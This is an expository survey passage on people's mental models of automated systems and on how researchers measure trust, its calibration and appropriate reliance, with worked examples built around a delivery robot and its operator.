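Rushby used the parallel comparison to analyse the autopilot surprise. He wrote down two beliefs that a pilot might plausibly hold, rather than trying to reconstruct the captain's own model. The first is that the climb mode controls how the aircraft climbs, while capture controls whether the climb has a limit. The second is that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it.

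Rushby's description of the autopilot has two variables, the climb mode (with four possible values) and whether capture is armed. A third variable records whether the pilot believes capture is armed. Six rules change these variables, four for the pilot's actions and two for approaching and reaching the chosen altitude. He left out speeds, climb rates and exact altitudes because the confusion concerns only the modes.

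The two models are consistent if the pilot expects a limit exactly when the autopilot will provide one, either because capture is armed or because the aircraft is already levelling off. Rushby gave this condition to Murφ, a program that tries the rules in every possible order, and it found a violation. If the pilot arms capture, the aircraft approaches the altitude, and the pilot then selects a climb mode, the pilot still expects a limit that the autopilot will no longer provide.

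Rushby argues that this method can find problems that experiments miss, since test pilots can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. He notes that in hardware and protocol design, exploring all of a simplified model usually reveals more problems than testing part of the real system. That experience may not fully apply to people, because engineers know much more about a circuit than about a pilot's beliefs. Rushby also knew about this surprise when he built his models, so the example shows that the method can reproduce a known problem, but not how many unknown ones it would find.

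He says he has no idea whether his description matches the real autopilot. A model learned from the autopilot itself could fill that gap, provided its inputs and outputs included the modes.

Researchers have since applied formal methods to many other cases. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review this work in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combine model checking with simulations of pilots and automation in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* to benefit from the strengths of both methods.

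### How much a user needs to know

Few people need to know everything about a system to use it safely. Rushby's hypothetical pilot has a mental model that omits the levelling-off mode, which would be a sensible simplification if the mode had no side effects. Like a learned model, a mental model therefore only needs to be good enough for the user's task.

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann worked out formal conditions for an adequate user model. Engineers first group the machine's states by the differences that matter for the task. A user model is adequate if it never puts the machine in the wrong group, never omits a relevant change that can happen, and never includes one that can't. Ben's model fails all three conditions. He thinks the robot is held when it is ready to go, he doesn't expect it to start on its own, and he believes in a release that does not exist.

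Heymann and Degani's *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* proposes a formal procedure for generating interfaces and user manuals. The procedure covers what information the interface provides, but not its graphic design.

Sébastien Combéfis, Dimitra Giannakopoulou, Charles Pecheur and Michael Feary used automata learning to find the smallest adequate user model. A model is adequate if it gives the user *full control*, which means that at every point she knows exactly which commands are available and expects every action the system might take on its own next. She may also expect other actions.

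The robot's lid, which opens only after a "stop", shows how much this can simplify a model. The controller and lid together need four states, because a standing robot that is ready to go can open its lid and a moving one can't. An operator needs only two:

- *Standing:* the lid will open, and the robot may move or stay where it is.
- *Moving:* the lid will not open, and the robot may stop or keep going.

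She can't predict when a standing robot will move off, but she always knows whether the lid will open, and no movement contradicts her model. She doesn't need to count clear readings. Ben's model fails this test as well, because he rules out a movement that can occur.

To find such a model automatically, the learning algorithm must determine which sequences the user's model has to allow, which it has to exclude, and which it may treat either way. It then searches for a small machine that meets these requirements. Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager's algorithm addresses a similar problem, separating two sets of sequences.

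However, full control can be too permissive a condition. A model in which a standing robot may move at any moment keeps Ben away from the wheels, but it satisfies the condition whether the robot waits two seconds or two hours. Someone who has to plan around the robot needs to know more. The smallest adequate model is also a target for training and design, and people may not learn it even if the manual explains it.

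### Do people have state machines in their heads?

All these comparisons treat a mental model as a state machine. Rushby (2016), in the slides for *Marktoberdorf NATO Summer School 2016, Lecture 4*, assumes that mental models are representations people can run forward in their minds, as a state machine would allow. Rushby acknowledges that this is debated and that mental models may instead be sets of rules that link a stimulus to a response, or may be both.

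Ana could be using either. Her belief amounts to two rules, "person means stop" and "clear means go", which a machine with one state can represent. Rules of this kind cannot describe the robot correctly, because its controller needs memory. Ben's belief also requires memory, but only of whether the robot has stopped.

People may not run larger state machines accurately in their heads. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman observed in 1983 that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people forget details and confuse similar devices, and that their ability to run their models is severely limited. A state machine in a computer, by contrast, always gives the same output for the same sequence of readings, and it can follow 100 readings as reliably as three.

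Researchers could test the assumption by asking someone to make predictions about many sequences. They could use half of her answers to fit a state machine and, separately, a set of rules, and see which better predicts the other half. Repeating some questions a week later would show how stable her answers are. If her answers varied a lot, a probabilistic model would describe them better than a deterministic one.

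The assumption does little harm when engineers are looking for design faults. Ben's machine represents an expectation that some people might have, and engineers can use it to find a dangerous sequence whether or not Ben reasons that way. The assumption matters more when they want to calculate how much a particular person trusts the robot, because the result depends on what she believes and how sure she is of it.

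### From a mental model to a level of trust

The Dagstuhl working group on mental models set out to formalise the trust relationship between a person and an autonomous system. Enkel and colleagues include only the abstract of the group's paper, *Mental Models, Human Models, Trust*, which was then in development and intended for a journal issue in 2024. The group starts from the idea that trust helps the trusting party better predict the other. It argues that humans have an inherent "trust module" that machines lack, and proposes a framework to address this. The abstract does not define a measure of trust.

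Zahedi and colleagues do define one, and they don't require a person to hold a single model. Their framework has three parts:

- the system's model of itself, which determines what it does;
- a set of models that the person thinks the system might be using, each with a probability;
- the person's own model of the task, including the ideal way to do it.

From her model of the task, the person forms a *contract*, a standard that she expects the system's behaviour to meet. Her trust increases with the probability she assigns to the system meeting it. To calculate this probability, one takes the chance of success under each model she considers possible, multiplies it by her probability for that model, and adds up the results:

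P(contract) = sum of P(contract | model) × P(model) over all models.

This could explain the operator's 88%. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot can detect people behind vans, and that 99% of blocked crossings would go well if it can and 77% if it can't. Her expectation is then 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.77 = 0.88.

The framework assumes that people update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. If she sees one blocked crossing fail, the probability that the robot can see behind vans drops from 50% to about 4%, and her trust drops to 78%. If the crossing succeeds instead, her trust rises only to 89%.

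The framework also separates trust from reliance. A person accepts the system's decision if accepting has a higher expected value than rejecting. Suppose the operator values a good crossing at 1, a zone entry at −10 and checking the camera at −1. She expects a good crossing 88% of the time, so leaving the robot unwatched is worth 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × (−10) = −0.32. This is better than −1, so she doesn't check. If she expected the true 80%, the value would be −1.2 and she would check, so her 8 percentage points of overtrust change her decision.

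In this framework, trust is *appropriate* when the probability a person assigns to the system meeting the contract equals the actual probability that it will. This condition expresses calibrated trust for one scenario as an equation.

One problem with the equation is that it compares only the totals, so errors in the person's beliefs can cancel out. The operator would reach exactly 80% if she thought there was about a 14% chance that the robot sees behind vans and an 86% chance that the other model is correct, although neither model has the right success rate. Her trust would be appropriate until something changed, such as a new sensor, and then she would have no sound basis for revising it.

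The other problem is that Zahedi and colleagues calculate the true probability from the system's model of itself. If that model is wrong, a person can satisfy the equation and still overtrust the system. Engineers could instead take the probability from a learned model that they have checked against the system's behaviour, which would connect the trustworthiness figure directly to a user's beliefs.

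### Testing the framework on people

Zahedi and colleagues tested some of these ideas on 123 people recruited online. Each participant played a buyer advising a company on whether to purchase a robot. They read about a task and the kinds of robot they might encounter, answered a 15-item trust questionnaire, watched a video of a robot at work, and answered the questions again.

There were three scenarios, one for each of Lee and See's categories, and each had a good and a bad version of the video:

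- *Performance:* the robot lifts a heavy block, or fails to.
- *Process:* the robot puts the accessible purple block in a bowl, or first moves red blocks out of the way to reach a less accessible one.
- *Purpose:* the robot helps the participant's friend win a block-stacking contest, or helps the friend's rival.

The table gives the change in each part of the questionnaire as an effect size (Cohen's *d*), which is the change in the average score divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. Each row is based on 18 to 22 people.

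| Scenario and video | Performance items | Process items | Purpose items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, good | +1.26 | +0.59 | +0.90 |
| Performance, bad | −1.83 | −0.70 | −1.31 |
| Process, good | +1.09 | +0.88 | +0.68 |
| Process, bad | +1.21 | +0.10 | +0.53 |
| Purpose, good | +0.69 | +0.54 | +0.56 |
| Purpose, bad | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.27 |

The results of the performance scenario matched the predictions. Trust rose when the robot lifted the block, trust fell when it didn't, and scores on the performance items changed most.

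In the process scenario, trust went up after the bad video, contrary to the hypothesis. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the video also showing the robot completing its task, which made it seem more capable. This explanation is reasonable, and the framework allows for it, but they gave it after seeing the result. To predict the direction, they would have needed to estimate how much each belief would change.

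In the purpose scenario, trust fell only slightly when the robot helped the rival, and the drop was not statistically significant. This may be partly because the questionnaire's purpose items measure faith that the robot will complete its task, and none covers whose side it is on. The statistical tests may also have been too weak. Their reported degrees of freedom (40 for a group of 21) fit a comparison between two separate groups, although the same people answered before and after the video. Such a test usually misses small changes that a paired test would detect.

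The experiment supports the general claim that changing people's beliefs about a robot can change how much they trust it, most clearly when the beliefs concern whether it can do the job. It did not test the equations. Zahedi and colleagues told participants which robots were possible but did not ask how likely each participant thought each one was, or calculate a probability of success to compare with the questionnaire scores. They also did not measure how often the robots succeeded, so the study cannot show whether anyone's trust was appropriate.

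## Measuring the trust people place in a system

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they infer it from what they can record. Liebherr and colleagues sort the methods into three families: self-report measures of what people say about their trust, behavioural measures of what they do with the system, and physiological measures of bodily responses such as sweating. *Developing AI Trust* (2024), an introduction for people who test military AI systems, mentions more than 60 proposed measures for AI and autonomous systems alone.

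### Questionnaires

Most studies use questionnaires to measure trust. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI this way. The table shows three well-known scales, with assessments of them that Liebherr and colleagues collected from the literature.

| Scale | Items | Answers | Sample item | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
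| Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) | 12 | 1 to 7 | "The system is deceptive." | reliable, but with doubts about its structure |
| Körber (2019) | 19 | 1 to 5 | "The system works reliably." | reliable and valid |
| Schaefer (2016) | 40, or 14 in a short version | 0% to 100% | "What percent of the time will this robot be responsible?" | reliable, but with weak validity |

A scale is reliable if it gives consistent scores, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Cronbach's alpha, a common index of reliability, is close to 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. A high alpha is not evidence of validity, because a scale made of twelve rewordings of one irrelevant question would also have a high alpha.

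Researchers use the Jian scale far more than any other trust scale. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) first described it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a report for the US Air Force. They studied which words people connect with trust and distrust, sorted the words into clusters, and used the clusters to write 12 statements. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), which covers research on human–robot interaction, object that the developers tested words rather than the statements they published, and did not report how they derived the statements from the words.

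Seven of the statements express trust ("I am confident in the system") and five express distrust. The developers found a correlation of about −0.95 between trust and distrust, so they treated them as two ends of one scale. Scharowski and colleagues tested this assumption on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a driverless car and one of a chatbot, and one of the two systems behaved badly. In the bad versions, the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian and the chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

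A model with a single underlying quantity did not fit the answers. A model that separated trust from distrust fitted better, though still not well by every index. One measure of misfit, which should be below 0.06, fell from 0.157 to 0.103. Both sets of items were reliable (alpha 0.94 and 0.88), and Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting a separate score for each.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) is more favourable to the original scale. In two studies with 270 people each, participants read descriptions of AI systems that performed well or badly, or treated users fairly or unfairly. Scores were clearly higher for the better systems. The researchers also found two factors, but they note that the split may only reflect the negative wording of some items, and they kept a single score. Using a single score could matter for the delivery robot. An operator who finds it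 dependable at open junctions and dangerous behind vans might agree with both trust and distrust items, and averaging them would suggest that she trusts it moderately in both situations.

The same researchers made a three-item version for repeated use, in which people report how confident they are in the system, how reliable they find it and whether they can trust it. Like the full scale, it predicted how strongly people intended to follow the system's recommendations. However, participants had only read about the system, and they reported their trust and intentions in the same sitting. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure behaviour.

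Körber's scale has subscales for the system's reliability and understandability, as well as for familiarity, the developers' intentions and a person's general propensity to trust. These help explain why someone trusts a system. A total over all of them would be harder to use, because two operators with identical beliefs about the robot could get different totals if one is more trusting of machines in general.

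### The missing unit

In Scharowski and colleagues' study, viewers gave the car that drove without any failure an average of 4.10 on the seven trust items, just above the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. It is hard to tell from this score how often they expected the car to fail. The scores show that viewers trusted this car more than the one that ignored a pedestrian (2.06), but not whether they trusted either car too much.

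People also use such scales differently, and correcting for this can make the problem worse. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) rescaled each person's ratings in an online search task so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. This is sensible for studying how trust rises and falls, but it loses the level of trust, because ratings that ran from 1 to 3 then look the same as ratings that ran from 7 to 9.

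Schaefer's percentages do not solve the problem, because "responsible" is not a requirement that anyone can check against a log, and an average over 40 such percentages is not the probability of any event. "Percent of the time" also does not specify the scenario, so even a well-informed operator might answer with the overall 97%, which matches neither kind of junction.

### Behaviour

Behavioural measures avoid the problem of how people use rating scales, but researchers have to rule out reasons other than trust for the behaviour. The examples below concern the operator who supervises the delivery robot.

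| Measure | What an observer records | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | She leaves a crossing unwatched. | She is busy with another robot. |
| Compliance | She does what the robot's software advises. | Company rules require it. |
| Takeover | She steers the robot herself. | She is in a hurry. |
| Monitoring | She opens the camera view often. | Her supervisor is standing behind her. |
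| Response time | She takes four seconds to react to an alert. | She was looking at another screen. |

How informative a measure is depends on the system. Liebherr and colleagues consider reaction time valuable for automated driving but of little use for a chatbot.

The effort of checking can change how much a person relies on a system while their trust stays the same. In the earlier example, the operator expected 88% of blocked crossings to go well. Leaving the robot unwatched was worth −0.32 to her and checking the camera −1, so she didn't check. Now suppose that on a quiet afternoon the camera view is already open, and checking is worth −0.2. She checks, because −0.2 is better than −0.32. An observer who used reliance as a measure of trust would report that her trust had fallen, but she still expects 88% of blocked crossings to go well. If the camera breaks and she has no other way to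 check or intervene, she will rely on the robot every time, whatever she believes.

In general, suppose she expects a success rate of *p*, checking costs *c*, and a good crossing and a zone entry are worth 1 and −10 to her, as before. She leaves the robot unwatched when

p − 10(1 − p) > −c, or p > (10 − c)/11.

The threshold is 82% when checking costs 1 and 89% when it costs 0.2. Seeing her rely on the system once therefore shows only that her expectation is above some threshold, which changes with her workload. Scharowski and colleagues go further and argue that studies that record only behaviour do not measure trust.

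Training can have the same effect as workload. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. According to *Developing AI Trust*, the operators had the time and ability to examine the tracks and stop the engagements. They did not, because the army had trained them to trust the system and not question it. A record of their actions would show full compliance, but not whether they were convinced or just following their training.

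### A robot in a smoke-filled building

An experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech shows how hard it can be to interpret behaviour. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), a robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, and did so badly for half of them. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke (Robinette, interview with WUSF, 2016). When the smoke detector went off, the participant came out and found the robot pointing towards an unfamiliar back exit without a sign. The door they had come in through was marked as an emergency exit.

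All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it perform poorly. Further trials with other kinds of failure brought the total to 42 people. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of them followed the robot, two waited beside it and three took the marked exit. In one version the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people did not leave the way they had come in.

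The researchers called this overtrust, but they also considered other explanations. The robot may have become an "authority figure" under time pressure, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports others from the paper. Participants may have realised they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Someone who followed it out of politeness relied on it without necessarily trusting it. The groups were also small. By the Clopper–Pearson method, 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate as low as 75%, so the robot's earlier mistakes may have had an effect that the experiment missed.

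People's own reports about a faulty robot were very different in an online experiment. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people to escape a virtual maze twice under time pressure, choosing each time whether to use a guide robot. After each round, participants reported whether they had trusted the robot. They could also answer that trust had played no part in their decision, a useful option that most questionnaires lack.

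Stated trust was 53% lower when the robot had performed poorly. It also agreed well with people's choices (correlation 0.745). If about half of the participants chose the robot, this correlation means that roughly one in eight said they trusted it but didn't use it, or the reverse. The real disagreement may be larger, because people reported their trust after choosing, and the question mentioned their choice, so they may have made their answers match it.

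A robot's mistakes lowered people's stated trust in it in a maze, but had no visible effect on people's behaviour in a smoky hallway. The participants were different, so this does not prove that anyone's stated trust was at odds with their behaviour. But stated trust in the maze would clearly have been a poor guide to behaviour in the hallway.

Later work has mostly used simulation. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a follow-up to the Georgia Tech work, describes physical evacuation experiments as difficult and costly, and leaves open which factors influence people's trust in the robot. In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), participants in a simulated emergency could follow either the robot or groups of people running to a different exit, and most followed the crowd. This fits the idea that how often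 people follow a robot depends on their alternatives as well as on the robot.

### Physiology

Physiological measures don't depend on what people choose to report and can pick up moment-to-moment changes, but the body has no response specific to trust.

Skin conductance rises with sweating, which is a sign of emotional arousal. The operator's skin conductance might rise as the robot approaches a parked van because she distrusts the robot, but a ringing phone could have the same effect. Heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, reflects the activity of the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the body without conscious control. It also changes when she climbs stairs. Liebherr and colleagues therefore advise considering the surroundings and the person's movement and medical history when choosing a measure.

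Eye trackers record where people look and for how long. Liebherr and colleagues suggest that a long gaze may indicate interest or trust, while quick shifts may indicate uncertainty or scepticism. When someone is supervising a robot, the opposite is at least as plausible, since a long look at the camera view may mean that she is checking on the robot. The same data can support either conclusion unless the researcher knows what the person was looking at and what her task was.

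Neural measures include electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. They can show how the brain responds to events that affect trust, but researchers must link a pattern of activity to a particular task before they can interpret it as evidence about trust. People must also lie still in an fMRI scanner, so it can't be used during most real work with robots.

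Researchers could put skin conductance readings in context by changing only the robot. They could show an operator the same crossing, blocked by a van, with a robot she has seen succeed and with one she has seen fail. A difference between the readings would then probably be a response to the robot and not to the van. The difference would still be in electrical units, with no obvious conversion into an expected success rate.

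### When to take each measure

Liebherr and colleagues recommend questionnaires before and after use, because answering one in the middle of a task is disruptive. Behavioural measures work only during use, so a questionnaire or interview is the main option for an operator who has never worked with the robot. Physiological measures are most common during use, but researchers can also take them from before the first encounter until after the last.

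Short questionnaires can fit into natural pauses in a task. Dekarske and colleagues had people rate three statements, including "I trust the autonomous searcher", after each of 63 rounds of their search task. A delivery robot's operator could answer one between crossings, but not while a pedestrian is stepping out from behind a van.

### Making trust comparable with a computed figure

The computed probability that the delivery robot's crossing goes well is about 80% when the view is blocked. A measure of trust can be compared with this figure only if it concerns the same scenario and requirement and uses the same scale. The question "How much do you trust the robot, from 1 to 7?" meets none of these conditions. An operator answering it may be thinking of open junctions or late parcels, and the answer is a rating rather than a probability.

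A researcher could instead ask, "Of the next 100 crossings with a blocked view, in how many will the robot stay out of everyone's safety zone?" If the operator answers 88, her answer is in the same unit as the computed 80.

The question also has to cover the same period as the figure her answer is compared with. If she treats crossings as independent, her expectations of 90% for clear views and 88% for blocked ones imply a 34% chance (0.9⁹ × 0.88) that a shift passes without a zone entry, whereas the model gives 73%. Asked directly about a shift, she might give a much higher number than 34%. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel found in 1973 that people tend to overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen. If her answer exceeded 73%, she would seem to overtrust the robot over a shift while undertrusting it at nine crossings out of ten.

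Scharowski and colleagues generally advise against single-question measures, which rarely go through the testing that a proper scale does. Researchers could easily check an operator's answer by also asking in how many of the 100 crossings the robot *will* enter someone's safety zone, to which a consistent operator would answer 12, and by repeating both questions a few days later.

Researchers can also test her answer against her behaviour by varying the penalty for checking. If she leaves the robot unwatched when the penalty is 1 but checks when it is 0.2, her expectation should be between 82% and 89%, which agrees with her answer of 88. This only works if the researchers know how much she cares about each outcome. For an operator who minds zone entries twice as much, the same two choices would imply an expectation between 90% and 94%. In a simulator, researchers could reduce this uncertainty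 by paying participants for each good crossing and charging them for each zone entry and each check.

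## Measuring whether trust is calibrated

The operator expects 88% of blocked-view crossings to go well, 8 points more than the 80% estimated from the log. Liebherr and colleagues' definition of calibrated trust needs some revision before a researcher can report this difference as overtrust.

### Gaps in the definition

Their definition treats a system as either trustworthy or not, but calibration needs levels of trustworthiness. The probability that the system satisfies the requirement provides these levels.

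Liebherr and colleagues define trust by *expected behaviour* but trustworthiness by *requirements*, so on a literal reading an operator can overtrust a robot even when her belief about it is accurate. Suppose a broken sensor makes the robot enter someone's safety zone at almost every busy junction, and the operator knows this. The robot behaves exactly as she expects, so by these definitions she trusts an untrustworthy robot, although she would never leave it unwatched.

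The trouble comes from the word "expect", which can mean *predict* or *demand*. A teacher who expects her class to be quiet may be demanding quiet while predicting noise. Liebherr and colleagues seem to mean demands, because they write that requirements capture users' expectations. It is clearer to define trust as the probability that a user assigns to the system satisfying her requirement, much as Zahedi and colleagues do with their "contract". Under this definition, the operator of the broken robot has almost no trust in it, and her trust is calibrated.

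The definition of "matches" also needs some tolerance, because nobody knows the robot's true success rates. The operator's estimate of 88% for blocked views is just above the Clopper–Pearson interval (71% to 87%) but well inside the Hoeffding interval (66% to 94%). Her estimate of 90% for clear views is below both intervals for those views. The evidence that she undertrusts the robot when its view is clear is therefore stronger than the evidence that she overtrusts it when its view is blocked, although the two gaps are almost the same size.

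Trust can also match a system's reliability by luck. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, point out that a good reputation or a human-like appearance can raise trust without making a system more reliable. They call the result unwarranted trust. Alon Jacovi and colleagues define trust as calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a robot succeeds 80% of the time and an operator expects that rate because of its friendly face, her estimate is correct, but she will still expect 80% after the sensor wears out. Researchers can detect this only by changing the robot's reliability and seeing whether her trust changes.

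### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Besides calibration, Lee and See ask for *resolution*, meaning that trust varies with the system's capability, and for *specificity*. Specificity can be functional, when trust attaches to a particular part of the system, or temporal, when trust changes with the situation and over time.

A simple measure of resolution is the difference in a person's trust between two scenarios divided by the difference in the system's success rate. The operator's trust differed by 2 points and the robot's success rate by 19, which gives a ratio of about 0.1. The ideal is 1. Good resolution doesn't guarantee good calibration, because someone who expected 89% with a clear view and 70% with a blocked one would have a ratio of exactly 1 but would undertrust the robot by 10 points in both scenarios.

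If an operator stops trusting the robot's driving because its parcel lock jams, their trust lacks functional specificity. People seem to generalise this way. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which one inaccurate system led people to check similar but independent systems more often and trust them less.

Researchers can easily miss poor specificity if they ask only about the system as a whole. Suppose another operator expects 97% of crossings to go well, whatever the view. Her estimate is almost exactly the robot's everyday average, but she overtrusts the robot by 17 points when the view is blocked and undertrusts it by 2 points when the view is clear. The errors nearly cancel out in the average because clear views are nine times as common.

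The operator would even count as well calibrated by the standard that statisticians apply to weather forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The operator forecasts a 97% chance that each crossing will go well, and about 97% of them do. But because she gives every crossing the same forecast, her forecasts have no resolution and don't help in deciding which crossings to watch.

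Checking calibration scenario by scenario reveals her error, but only if the scenarios are narrow enough. The 80% for blocked views could be an average of, say, 95% behind hedges and 65% behind vans. An operator who expected 80% at both would make the same error on a smaller scale. Researchers who report that trust is calibrated should therefore list the scenarios they distinguished.

### When a mismatch matters

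How much an error in trust matters depends on the decisions it affects. Suppose a zone entry costs the operator 20, supervising a crossing costs 1, and supervision always prevents an entry. (These costs replace the ones in the earlier examples.) If an unsupervised crossing succeeds with probability *p*, it costs 20(1 − *p*) on average, which is less than the cost of supervision only if *p* is above 0.95.

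The robot is above this threshold with a clear view and below it with a blocked one, so the cheapest policy is to supervise only the blocked crossings:

| Policy | Cost with a clear view | Cost with a blocked view | Average cost per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never supervise | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.58 |
| Supervise blocked crossings only | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Always supervise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

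The operator who expects 97% everywhere never supervises, because 97% is above the threshold, and her loss is 0.58 per crossing. The original operator, who expects 90% and 88%, supervises everything, and her loss is 1.00. Her belief about blocked crossings is closer to the truth, and she is right to supervise them, but her loss is higher because she also supervises the nine crossings in ten that don't need it.

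An error in trust therefore does harm only if it puts the person on the wrong side of the threshold, so an error of 5 points can do more harm than an error of 30.

The threshold depends on how well supervision works. If a supervisor prevented only half of the zone entries, perhaps because the robot was hard to stop in time, supervising would cost 1 + 10(1 − *p*) and would be worthwhile only when *p* was below 0.90.

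Uncertainty about the success rates can also change the decision. A cautious operator might leave the robot alone only if the lower end of the 95% interval is above the threshold. For clear views, Hoeffding's lower bound (0.947) fails this test and Clopper–Pearson's (0.982) passes. She would therefore supervise every crossing if she used Hoeffding's bound, but only those with blocked views if she used Clopper–Pearson's, a difference of 0.72 per crossing. Clopper–Pearson's narrower interval is the better choice here. An operator who only wanted the lowest average cost would use the best estimate, 0.99, so the choice of interval wouldn't matter.

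### How researchers have measured calibration

Wischnewski and colleagues searched more than 1,000 papers for experiments that tried to calibrate people's trust in automation and found 96. They included a study only if the researchers knew or defined how capable the system was, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a rise in trust is an improvement. In most of the studies, the researchers set the system's reliability themselves, for instance by programming a simulated aid to be right 80% of the time. They didn't need a learned model, but their methods can't be applied to a real robot until someone has estimated its reliability. The survey includes no field studies and only a few experiments with experts.

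It distinguishes three ways of measuring calibration. The most common, a *relative measure*, compares people's trust in a more reliable system with their trust in a less reliable one. Like the questionnaire scores for the two driverless cars, it shows that people notice a difference, but not whether they overtrust either system, so Wischnewski and colleagues advise against relative measures.

A *correlational measure* shows how closely trust follows reliability across several levels. Stephanie Merritt and colleagues measured "trust sensitivity", which is how much a person's trust changes when the automation's reliability changes. This can help to show whether trust responds to the system or to something irrelevant, such as a friendly face. But the correlation can be high even when the level of trust is wrong. Suppose someone uses four systems with reliabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% and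 expects them to be right 90%, 92%, 94% and 96% of the time. The correlation is 1, but she overtrusts every system, the least reliable one by 30 points. Merritt and colleagues also warn that people with very high trust sensitivity may overreact to changes.

With a *behavioural measure*, researchers work out how a person should ideally use the system and record how far she departs from that. The survey found 18 papers that did this. In one, by Theodore Jensen and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images, checking each image themselves or leaving it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could use the aid's reliability to calculate the ideal number of images to delegate. In one condition, delegating 18 images would count as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust.

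This approach can identify excessive reliance, but not its cause. Guznov and colleagues, also cited in the survey, found that people relied more on a system when their workload increased. The approach also requires that people can accept or reject each of the system's decisions. A passenger in a driverless car mostly accepts or rejects the whole system, so researchers can observe little except when she takes over.

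People in these experiments generally trusted reliable systems more than unreliable ones. Some studies also found that people overtrusted systems of low reliability and undertrusted systems of high reliability, the same pattern as the operator's 90% and 88%. Part of this pattern may come from the measurement. If the true rate is 99%, a careless answer can be far too low but at most one percentage point too high, so careless answers will look like undertrust on average.

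Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that trust and capability cannot be compared directly because their underlying scales differ. That is true when trust is rated from 1 to 7, but answers to the question about the next 100 blocked crossings can be compared directly with capability. However, that question covers only what Lee and See call "performance". Nobody has an equivalent unit for trust in a system's process or purpose, and Wischnewski and colleagues' survey considers only whether trust matches capability.

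### Appropriate reliance on advice

Researchers who study AI systems that give advice often measure *appropriate reliance* instead of calibrated trust. In its simplest form, appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured it from people's decisions, ten of which used this simple form.

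Suppose a program analyses the robot's camera image and advises the operator either to let the robot cross or to make it wait. Following correct advice 94% of the time doesn't show that she relies on the program appropriately, because she may have intended to do the same thing anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards, and count only the cases where the first decision differed from the advice.

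From these cases they calculate two ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out in full:

- *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) = number of times the person switched from a wrong decision to correct advice ÷ number of times her first decision was wrong and the advice was correct;
- *relative self-reliance* (RSR) = number of times the person kept a correct decision despite wrong advice ÷ number of times her first decision was correct and the advice was wrong.

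For the operator and her program, 100 crossings might turn out as follows. She never changes her mind when the advice agrees with her.

| First decision | Advice | Crossings | Final decision correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 70 | 70 |
| wrong | correct | 20 | 15 |
| correct | wrong | 8 | 4 |
| wrong | wrong | 2 | 0 |

By the simple measure, she follows 85 of 90 pieces of correct advice, or 94%. But 70 of those 85 only confirmed what she already thought. Her RAIR is 15/20, or 75%, and her RSR is 4/8, or 50%.

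She makes 89 correct decisions with the program's advice, compared with 78 without it. The program alone would have made 90, so she would have done slightly better by always following it. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. She would have met this standard if she had kept her correct decision in two more of the eight cases where the program was wrong.

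The two ratios can change independently, which is a good reason to report both. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with 200 people, explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR.

Researchers have not agreed on this approach. Of the 22 experiments, ten used it and two used a "technology dominance" view, which compares the odds of helpful and harmful influence. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares the different views. When someone gives up a wrong decision for correct advice, Schemmer and colleagues count it as correct reliance, but under the dominance view it is "beneficial over-reliance". Readers comparing rates of over-reliance across papers therefore need to check which view each paper takes.

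All these measures score decisions by their outcomes. If the program is right in 95% of cases like the present one, following it is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong, yet the measures still count that decision against the operator. Schemmer and colleagues accept that people cannot detect random errors and should, when errors are random, follow whichever is better on average, their own judgement or the program. They designed their measure for systematic errors, which a person might learn to recognise. In most real tasks the errors are probably a mixture of both kinds, and the two ratios don't separate them.

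### Relying too much or in the wrong places

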